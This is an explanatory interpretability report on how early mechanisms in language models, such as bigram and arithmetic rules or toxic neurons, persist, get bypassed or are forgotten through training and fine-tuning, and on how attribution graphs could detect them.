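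Nikankin and colleagues tracked how these rules developed in Pythia-6.9B by examining it every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest of these checkpoints with good arithmetic, to the end of training. The final set of rules built up gradually. At the intermediate checkpoints, an average of 79% of the rules' contribution to performance came from neurons that already followed the same rule as they would at the end. The model therefore mostly kept its early rules and added to them.

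The remaining 21% came from neurons whose rules did not last to the end. Nikankin and colleagues say that these rules slowly become vestigial, but they did not test what the neurons do in the finished model. Training may have erased the rules, or the neurons may still make a small contribution. Some of the turnover may also come from the counting method, which included a neuron only if it was among the most important in its layer and matched a rule closely enough. A neuron near either threshold could drop out of the count with almost no change in what it did.

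They also looked for an older mechanism of a different kind. At each checkpoint, they removed up to 25 neurons per layer, choosing neurons whose rules applied to the prompt. Removing all 25 in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so they found no sign of an independent mechanism that could take over. An earlier mechanism that never achieved good accuracy could have formed and disappeared before step 23,000.

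When a model adds up many weak rules, there may be no single, clearly better mechanism to take over from an old rule. The old rule keeps receiving a gradient as long as their combined output can still improve and the rule is right more often than not. Most of the early arithmetic rules were probably never superseded in the sense used here. The same could be true of other early features that help with only part of a task.

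### What preference training leaves in place

The age of a mechanism in a finished model is hard to establish. Fine-tuning, in which developers train a pre-trained model further on a narrower task, makes this easier because any feature the pre-trained model already had is older than anything fine-tuning added.

Unused weights also shrink little during fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) note in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that the learning rate is often ten to a thousand times lower than the pre-training average. With a learning rate of 0.000003, a hundred times lower than in the earlier example, and a weight decay of 0.1, an unused weight shrinks by only 0.06% in 2,000 steps. Old features should therefore survive fine-tuning unless gradient updates weaken them.

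In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to produce less toxic text, with fewer insults and obscenities. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely, and the other less likely, than in the original model.

The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over its neurons,

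$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the residual stream, $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $v_i$ is the vector that the neuron adds when it is active. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked the 128 neurons whose $v_i$ pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. Many of these directly raise the scores of insults and obscenities.

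DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. But it hardly changed $k_i$ or $v_i$ for these neurons, or any other weights in the model. The directions before and after DPO had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical. Small changes in many earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream $x$, which then activated the toxic neurons less.

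Lee and colleagues trace much of this shift to neurons that are nearly inactive. In GPT-2, such a neuron has a small negative value instead of zero, so if training moves its $v_i$ slightly in one direction, the neuron pushes the residual stream slightly in the opposite direction. Thousands of these pushes can move the stream without any single weight changing much. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small and widespread because DPO penalises departures from the original model.

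They describe the old features as bypassed. In this report's terms, a toxic neuron that is still somewhat active is a retained side mechanism. One that the shift has completely silenced is closer to a dormant backup, because its weights would affect the output again only if the shift failed.

#### How much does bypassing explain?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later disputed part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, co-authored. They measured how much of the improvement comes from lower activations in toxic neurons. In each original model, they changed only these neurons' activations, setting them to their average values after DPO. If bypassing these neurons explained the improvement, this should have made the original model nearly as harmless as the trained one.

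Changes to the most toxic neurons explained only a minority of the drop in toxicity from direct preference optimization (DPO). In GPT-2 medium, changing the 256 most toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210, so these neurons accounted for 24% of the improvement. In three larger models, the share was 16.5% (Mistral-7B), 3.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 2.5% (Gemma-2-2B).

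Most of the drop in toxicity came from small changes in activity across all the feed-forward neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the neurons in each model contributed less to the toxic direction and the rest contributed more, so the changes nearly cancelled but left a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues changed only the neurons that contributed less, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two of the models and almost as far in the other two. Part of the drop came from greater activity in neurons that counteract toxic text.

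This correction is more about how DPO works than about whether the old features remain. In all four models, the vectors that the neurons add had barely changed, as in the earlier study. In GPT-2, the 256 neurons are only about 0.3% of the total, so 24% is a large share for them. The result also suggests that toxicity never came from a few neurons alone. If thousands of neurons each contribute a little, a researcher who follows only the most obvious ones will miss most of the old mechanism and most of what fine-tuning did to it.

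### Old abilities inside new ones

Jain and colleagues argue that fine-tuning usually adds a small transformation, which they call a *wrapper*, on top of an old ability. If $C$ is the old ability and $g$ the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes $g(C(x))$ for an input $x$. They tested this mainly in settings where they knew the old ability exactly. They set some models' weights using a program that turns a known procedure into a transformer, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. They also report supporting results from language models trained on simple children's stories.

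In one task, a model that can count one letter in a string, such as *a*, is fine-tuned to count another, such as *b*. If every training string has three more *b*s than *a*s, the model can get them all right by counting the *a*s and adding 3. Its answers on the training strings would suggest that it had learned to count *b*s, but it would answer 7 for a new string with four of each letter, because it would still be counting *a*s.

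The old counter is a reused part because the new answer depends on it. The toxic neurons in GPT-2 are different, since the trained model relies on them less than before. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuned models generally kept the old ability but changed how they used it. A simple probe could often still recover the original model's answer from the fine-tuned model's activations. In the counting example, the characteristic mistakes would show that the model uses this answer, which the probe alone would not show.

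The wrappers were often confined to a small part of the network, whereas DPO changed weights slightly throughout GPT-2. Lee and colleagues think this may be because DPO penalizes departures from the original model and ordinary fine-tuning does not. This is hard to judge because the models and tasks also differ a great deal. Jain and colleagues designed tasks for which an old ability was useful, at least as a shortcut. Longer fine-tuning, or a task for which the model has no relevant ability, might change the model more.

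### How a feature is forgotten

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at what it did before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe this at the level of single features. They represent feature $i$ by a vector $\phi_i$, whose direction and length show how a layer encodes it. Further training can rotate the vector or change its length, and either change can make the feature harder to read. Their measure of how clearly a layer encodes a feature is its *allocated capacity*,

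$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2},$$

where the sum covers all the features in the layer, including $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. If its only neighbour has the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it, the capacity is $1/1.25 = 0.8$. If it then fades to a tenth of its length while the neighbour stays the same, its capacity falls to about 0.04, because the neighbour now drowns it out. Had the two been at right angles, fading would have left the capacity at 1. A faded feature can therefore remain readable if it has a direction to itself.

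A feature can also keep its capacity but become useless if its vector rotates and later layers still read the old direction. In principle those layers could adjust and recover the feature, whereas information is lost when a feature loses capacity. Stecher and colleagues produced the reverse mismatch by putting old directions back into models whose later layers had adapted to the new ones.

To work out which features are most at risk, Masip and colleagues analyse a simple model that learns one task and then another. On average, each step of training on the second task changes an old feature's vector by

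$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j\,\Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\Big)\,w.$$

Here $w$ is the direction the new task reads, $\gamma_j$ is how strongly this reading relies on feature $j$, and $\Sigma_{ij}$ is how strongly features $i$ and $j$ are active together. $\beta_i$ measures how well feature $i$ predicts the right answer to the new task. The bracket compares what the model predicts when the feature is active with what it should predict.

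If the new task never activates the feature, $\Sigma_{ij}$ and $\beta_i$ are both zero and only weight decay changes the vector. The worst case is a feature that the new task activates often but that now has to support the opposite answer. For example, fine-tuning on articles about New Haven, where "New" appears often and "York" is usually wrong, would put a detector for "New" at greater risk than fine-tuning on recipes that never use the word.

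This result depends on strong simplifications. The model has one layer of features, takes their activity as given and adjusts their vectors directly. In a deep network, a feature also depends on the earlier layers that compute it, so a change there can weaken it even if the new task never uses it. Masip and colleagues apply the framework to a real network in a case study with crosscoders, but that network is an image classifier that learns groups of pictures one after another. For language models, the framework so far mainly describes what might happen. It also leaves out the kind of bypassing that Lee and colleagues found, where the toxic neurons' vectors stay almost the same and only their activity falls.

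### A concept with two definitions

Fine-tuning could also leave two versions of a concept in one model. Suppose a pre-trained model represents an elephant by a combination of properties such as grey, big and mammal, and one of its circuits uses this combination to predict that elephants fear mice. Fine-tuning then teaches the model which words score well in Scrabble, and newer circuits use a combination that also includes high-scoring. The fine-tuning text contains nothing about what animals fear, so the older circuit receives no gradient to update its definition and keeps using the original combination.

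The two versions overlap so much that a feature dictionary might list them as one. Matching features by when they are active, as Stecher and colleagues did, would probably pair the original with either version. A researcher might then conclude that the old feature had shifted slightly, even though the original was still in use alongside a revised copy. Two versions can also coexist when the revision adds no meaningful property. If fine-tuning moves the direction for "elephant" a little to keep it clear of other features, newer circuits may use the new direction while older ones still use the old one.

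A precise enough tool would show two closely related features, each with its own circuit. To check this, a researcher could change only the part of the representation that fine-tuning added. Predictions from the newer circuit should change, while the prediction about mice should stay the same.

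## What persistence would look like in an attribution graph

An attribution graph is close to such a tool. It shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the model's next word. If the bigram rule still helps to produce "York" after "New", the graph might show the rule's path beside the newer mechanism's, or show the newer mechanism running through the rule. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced this version of the graph, and Anthropic has applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it released in 2024.

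### How researchers build a graph

Single neurons in a feed-forward layer often respond to many unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues instead train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature dictionary that takes the input of the feed-forward layers and predicts their output. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is

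$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and each matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the directions that those features write. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at any one token.

Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which on its own is only a rough copy of the original. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add *error nodes*, which supply whatever part of each layer's output the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream, as well as the attention patterns,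 which determine how much each position in the text draws on every other position. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, though not necessarily by the same mechanism.

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. With attention and rescaling frozen, the effect of one node on another is a simple product. The edge from feature $s$ to node $t$ is

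$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection. If a "New" feature has strength 4 and its connection to "York" has weight 0.15, it adds 0.6 to the score of "York". A negative edge means that the feature lowers the score or inhibits another feature. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so they account for all of its activity. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method can't explain where the errors come from.

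Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $\tilde A$ is the resulting table, then

$$\tilde A + \tilde A^2 + \tilde A^3 + \dots = (I-\tilde A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the influence of each node on every other along paths of one step, two steps, three steps and so on. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. In one example this left 55 nodes. Raising the node threshold to 95% left 236. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, a compromise between keeping the important paths and ending up with something a person can read.

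### What to expect for each fate

Suppose a text about the Statue of Liberty ends in "New". A newer mechanism recognises the topic and raises the score of "York". The old bigram rule would raise that score whatever the topic. What happened to the old rule affects both the intact model's graph and the graph a researcher would get by suppressing the newer mechanism and drawing it again.

| Fate of the old rule | Intact model | Newer mechanism suppressed |
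|---|---|---|
| Retained side mechanism | A weak separate path to "York" | The same path, now a larger share of the total |
| Reused part | Upstream of the newer mechanism, on the main path | Active, but the path to "York" is gone |
| Dormant backup | Missing, or without a path to "York" | A new path to "York" |
| Residue | Active without a path to "York", or missing | No change |
| Removal | Missing | Missing |

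An attribution graph would show any part of the bigram rule that bypasses the layers as an edge from the token "New" to "York". Unlike a crosscoder, the graph can show this part of the old rule even if no dictionary has learned a feature for it.

A feature's absence from the graph doesn't establish what happened to it, because the graph normally includes only features that are active on the prompt. To find a dormant backup, the researcher has to suppress the newer mechanism in the original model, let the later layers and attention patterns respond, and build a new graph from the resulting activations. Deleting the mechanism's nodes from an existing graph wouldn't reveal the backup. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, which would include a backup that switches on under this suppression. To distinguish a backup from the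 kind of counterweight Ahmad and colleagues describe, the researcher could suppress the newer mechanism gradually and build a new graph at each step.

A feature for "New" with no path to "York" may still be useful on other prompts, as the lookalike colour features were in Anthropic's test with the hex value of green. To call it residue, a researcher would need graphs for a wide range of text, as well as ablations.

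### When pruning removes the old path

In an invented graph, the score of "York" is 10.0. Two features of the newer mechanism contribute 5.0 and 3.9, the old rule contributes 0.6, and error nodes contribute 0.5. The two largest contributions make up 89% of the total, so keeping the top 80% drops the old rule. Ameisen and colleagues' published procedure keeps nodes only while their running total is within the threshold, so it would also drop the feature that contributes 3.9. At 95% the old rule is kept, since 5.0, 3.9 and 0.6 add up to 9.5.

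The old rule is therefore a retained side mechanism that the default graph doesn't show. It supplies 6% of the margin, about what one might expect given that the old mechanism in the earlier calculation supplied 8%.

The old rule is even easier to lose when the main paths are longer. Suppose each of the two main features gets all its input from its own earlier feature. These earlier features have the same influence on "York" as the ones they feed, so they add another 8.9 to the total that the procedure divides up, bringing it to 18.9, excluding prompt tokens. The four features of the newer mechanism account for 94.2% of this total, and adding the old rule brings the share to 97.4%. A node threshold of 95% now drops the old rule, although it contributes as much to "York" as before.

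Another path can also cancel the old one. Suppose a later feature lowers the score of "York" by 0.6, bringing the total to 9.4. The old rule is still working, but it has no net effect on the answer. The result of ablating the old rule depends on what activates the suppressing feature. If the old rule activates it, the suppressing feature turns off too and the score stays at 9.4, as it would for residue. If something else activates it, the score falls to 8.8. An edge from the old feature to the suppressing one would show that the first case applies.

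Pruning can hide this arrangement. It uses absolute values, so the two opposing contributions don't cancel, and the influence adds up to 10.6 in the simple version of the example. At 95%, the node procedure can keep only one of them, because the total with both would be 95.3%. The pruned graph might therefore show the old path without the path that cancels it. Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero instead, which would hide the suppression altogether. A study of old features should record the signed contributions before pruning.

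### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Real graphs contain structures that look much like these. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues report that this two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that a model could learn by memorising similar sentences.

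The shortcut looks like a retained side mechanism. To test the longer path, which goes through the state, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Texas features and activated features for California. Haiku then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This suggests that the longer path outweighs the shortcut, but the test was stronger than an ordinary ablation. They set the inhibited features to a negative multiple of their normal strength, which pushes against an answer as well as withdrawing support for it. The result doesn't measure the shortcut's own contribution.

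The graph also doesn't show which path came first in training. Haiku may have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin first, since that seems cruder than working through the state. Or it may have learned general facts about Texas first and memorised this pair later, after seeing it often enough. Training could also have strengthened both paths together.

#### Rough and exact addition

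When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum at about 92, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Late features combine the two into 95. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the path for the final digit but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98.

The exact path supplies only the last digit, so the answer still depends on the estimate for the rest. The estimate therefore isn't a superseded feature, even if it formed first and may look like an early attempt that a more exact method replaced. Ameisen and colleagues connect these features with the many small arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, and the paths seem to be such rules feeding into one another.

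The 18-layer research model has features similar to Haiku's but less precise, and it answered 98.6% of two-digit additions correctly, against 100% for Haiku. The smaller model is fully trained and has a different capacity, and Haiku may have reached its method by another route, so the smaller model can't stand in for Haiku early in training.

One addition feature behaves as a reused part should. It responds when the model has to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues also found it active in academic citations, where the volume number and the journal's first year determine the year of publication. Volume 36 of a journal whose count starts from 1959, for example, was published in 1995. Inhibiting the feature had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but it affected later features for sums strongly enough to change the answer. Replacing it with a feature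 for adding 9 and 9 changed the answer from 1995 to 1998.

A graph that included only direct edges to the answer would make this feature look unimportant. Its place in the graph shows that other computations depend on it, but not that it formed for simple sums and was later used in citations. It might have formed from citations and tables of figures, which are common in ordinary text.

A feature can also fit two fates at once. Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Its "4 + 5" features directly raise the score of 9, which is the wrong answer here, and also activate features that use 9 as a step towards 27. If answering the sum immediately was an older behaviour, then the newer mechanism reuses these features while their direct effect still slightly favours the wrong answer. A study that assigned each feature a single fate would miss one of these roles. It would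 be better to classify the connections, with the edge to the output 9 as a possible side mechanism and the edge towards 27 as evidence of reuse.

#### A count that becomes more exact

Haiku can also predict where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how it counts the characters since the last line break. The model has to compute this count because it receives tokens rather than characters.

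Attention heads in the first layer roughly estimate the number of characters on the line. They multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Heads in the second layer make a similar calculation but also use the first estimate. Five important heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and 11 heads from the first two layers account for 97%.

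The rough count is therefore an input to the better one, so ablating it should damage both. This is the clearest case here of a more exact mechanism using a crude result. The model computes the rough count in an earlier layer each time it reads a line, but this doesn't show which count it learned first. The heads in both layers may have developed together during training, or the first layer may have learned to adjust for token length after the second had begun to count.

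Researchers could probably find out when each part of this example developed during training. Gurnee and colleagues note that earlier work identified line-break prediction as a distinct skill of the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. A researcher could use Pythia's checkpoints to measure how accurate the count is after each layer throughout training. If the first layer's estimate became useful well before the second layer improved on it, and ablating that estimate at the end of training still damaged the exact count, that would be good evidence that the model reused an older mechanism.

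### Attention and the previous word

All these graphs leave out how the model computes where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that name, which is the interesting part of the computation.

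This gap matters because a newer mechanism may use old features only to direct attention. Previous-token features, which help induction heads find the word to repeat, are a likely example. In a graph with frozen attention, such a feature could be active but have no path to the answer, and so be mistaken for residue.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a method for filling the gap. The score that determines how much a head attends from one position to another depends on the residual stream at both. If features with strengths $a_i$ and directions $u_i$ are active at the position doing the attending, and features with strengths $b_j$ and directions $v_j$ are active at the other, then

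$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\,(u_i^{\top} W v_j) + \text{terms for biases and errors},$$

where $W$ is a matrix of the head's weights. Each term shows how strongly one pair of features draws the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so that a researcher can start from an edge and look up why the heads behind it attended where they did.

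On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads searched both for any name and for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the earlier "Sally", other heads had copied the information that the previous word was "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues turned down the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature only where it guided these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

A bigram rule would make much the same prediction after "Aunt". The result is what we would expect if a crude rule took over when a newer mechanism failed, but the rule may have been contributing all along while "Sally" outweighed it. Comparing graphs of the original and damaged runs could distinguish a backup from a mechanism that was already contributing. Neither graph would show that the source of these common names was older than the copying, or even that it was a bigram rule, because the model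 could also infer from the rest of the sentence that it needs an aunt's name.

To track individual heads in the extended method, Kamath and colleagues use separate dictionaries for the residual stream at each layer instead of a transcoder. Effects through the feed-forward layers are then no longer linear, so the edges may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt. The method is better at explaining why a head attends to one position than why it doesn't attend to others. Heads also compensate for one another. The researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to change the answer, but on fewer than half as many when they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed. An old head that compensates in this way would be easy to miss in the graph of an undamaged model.

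### Errors in the dictionary

In the invented example, the error nodes contributed 0.5 and the old rule 0.6. If the dictionary had no feature for the old rule, the rule's contribution would have gone into the error nodes. This is a serious possibility for the bigram rule, which seems to be older than most of Pythia's sparse features.

Error nodes can account for much of the computation. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, only 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to prompt tokens, and the rest began at error nodes. The share depends on the prompt and the dictionary. In a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so the readable part of a circuit depends on a part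 that nobody has interpreted.

A dictionary can also make a precise mechanism look crude. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of years before it. In the new graph, the most influential feature behind one likely answer favoured large numbers, especially those above 60, largely regardless of the starting year. Other features did depend on the starting year.

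The earlier study of the same model described neurons that did take the starting year into account, so the crude first feature may come from the way the transcoder divided up what those neurons compute. Someone looking for older features that persist might instead interpret it as an old rule for naming a large number, which later features refine. Goodfire could notice the difference because researchers had already studied this mechanism by other means, a check that isn't available for most mechanisms.

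The transcoder's long-range connections create a related difficulty. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks about Copenhagen, a graph built with separate transcoders for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with first-layer features that write directly to later layers. This makes the graph much simpler, but Ameisen and colleagues note that it can misrepresent the model. The layer-by-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph didn't. A cross-layer graph might similarly show an old feature as a separate path to the answer when its effect actually passes through several later steps that reuse it.

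Interventions on the original model can catch some of these mistakes. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72, which is good enough for finding likely mechanisms. A weak old path is harder to confirm, because its effect may be no larger than the disagreement between the replacement model and the original. Predictions of an intervention's effects also become less accurate over many layers, so they are less reliable for an old feature near the input.

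### One prompt at a time

Each graph describes a single prompt. If the old and new rules disagree on that prompt, as they would after "New" in an article about New Haven, a surviving bigram rule should still have a positive edge to "York". Features that suppress "York" may be active only on prompts like this. One good example would show that the old rule can contribute, but not how often it does or whether it lowers the model's average loss.

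Averaging over many graphs requires features that mean the same thing in each one, but large dictionaries tend to split general features into specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature for saying "during" that was active on all twelve. They usually group related features by hand, which works for a single graph. However, a researcher who decides separately for each prompt which features belong to the old rule could easily create the pattern they are looking for.

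One can look at the transcoder's weights directly, without choosing a prompt, but this brings back the problem of telling leftovers from interference. Even among the strongest positive connections that Ameisen and colleagues examined, many link features that are never active together. Weighting connections by how often both features are active removes much of the interference, but it would also remove an unused leftover.

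Lindsey and colleagues also chose their case studies from the prompts where their graphs gave satisfying insight, which they estimate was about a quarter of those they tried. Several clear examples of parallel paths in Haiku therefore don't show how common such paths are.

### Comparing graphs across training

To date the paths, researchers could draw graphs for the same prompts at several checkpoints. Pythia is a good choice because other researchers have already tracked its features through training. The checkpoints should include the randomly initialized network, the period when the bigram rule dominates, several points while the newer mechanism forms, and the finished model. The prompts could be split evenly between those where the old and new rules predict the same word and those where they predict different words.

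The graphs would need a shared list of features, so that "New" at an early checkpoint corresponds to "New" at a late one. Each checkpoint would also need its own way of computing a feature's strength from its own activations. An ordinary crosscoder computes a single strength per feature for all checkpoints, so it could make a feature appear active in the finished model when it was active only at an early checkpoint. Training could encourage corresponding features to be active on the same text while allowing their directions to change. But it shouldn't force them to be equally active, or the dictionary would create the persistence that the study is supposed to measure.

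With such a dictionary, each fate would change the edges differently over training. If the older feature remained as a side mechanism, the edge from "New" to "York" would weaken but stay above zero. If it were reused as a part, that edge might fade while edges from "New" to the newer mechanism grew. If it became residue, it would stay active but lose its outgoing edges, and if it were removed, it would stop activating too. If it became a dormant backup, it would lose its path in the ordinary graphs but regain it at late checkpoints when the researcher suppressed the newer mechanism.

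The size of each contribution matters more than whether it survives pruning. If the old rule adds 0.6 to the score of "York" throughout training while the total grows from 1.0 to 10.0, default pruning would keep the rule in the graph early on and remove it at the end, even though the rule hasn't changed. A graph can also make an old feature appear to persist when it hasn't, if a newer feature receives the old one's number in the dictionary.

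Researchers would have to track error nodes in the same way. Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoder reconstructed the first checkpoint better than the last. If a shared transcoder also reconstructed the last checkpoint less well, part of an old path might move into the error nodes late in training and seem to fade. A second dictionary and further training runs of the model would serve as controls.

The last step would be to test the graphs' predictions with double ablation in the original models, allowing attention to change in response. If a graph shows the old rule upstream of the newer mechanism, blocking only the connection between them should cause most of the drop in the score of "York". If it shows a separate path, blocking that connection should have little effect, and removing the old path should lower the score by roughly the amount shown on its edge.

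Such a study would take a lot of computing time but would be feasible. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features, for a model with 2 billion parameters, takes about 210 hours to train on one H100, a common AI training processor. Ten checkpoints might take around 2,100 hours, not counting repeat runs. Drawing the graphs is much faster. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times for similar graphs of Qwen-3 language models, ranging from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. At a minute each, graphs for 100 prompts at ten checkpoints would take about 17 hours.

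Some of this design already exists for fine-tuning. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained to reason through problems, using features that represent only the changes between them. One of its graphs shows what leads the reasoning model to write "Wait" before reconsidering an answer. The largest contributions come from new features that promote words like this. But similar words earlier in the text also contribute directly, which is consistent with the base model's parameters still copying them by induction.

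The order is clearer here than in Haiku, because the base model existed before the new features. The graph appears to show a newer mechanism with an older one still contributing. However, copying "Wait" may never have been the main way the model decided when to reconsider, in which case nothing has superseded it. The method also treats the base model only as a medium through which the new features interact, so the base model's own features don't appear as nodes. Identifying which of them do the copying, and whether the new features depend on them, would require an ordinary attribution graph of the base model and ablations of both sets of features.
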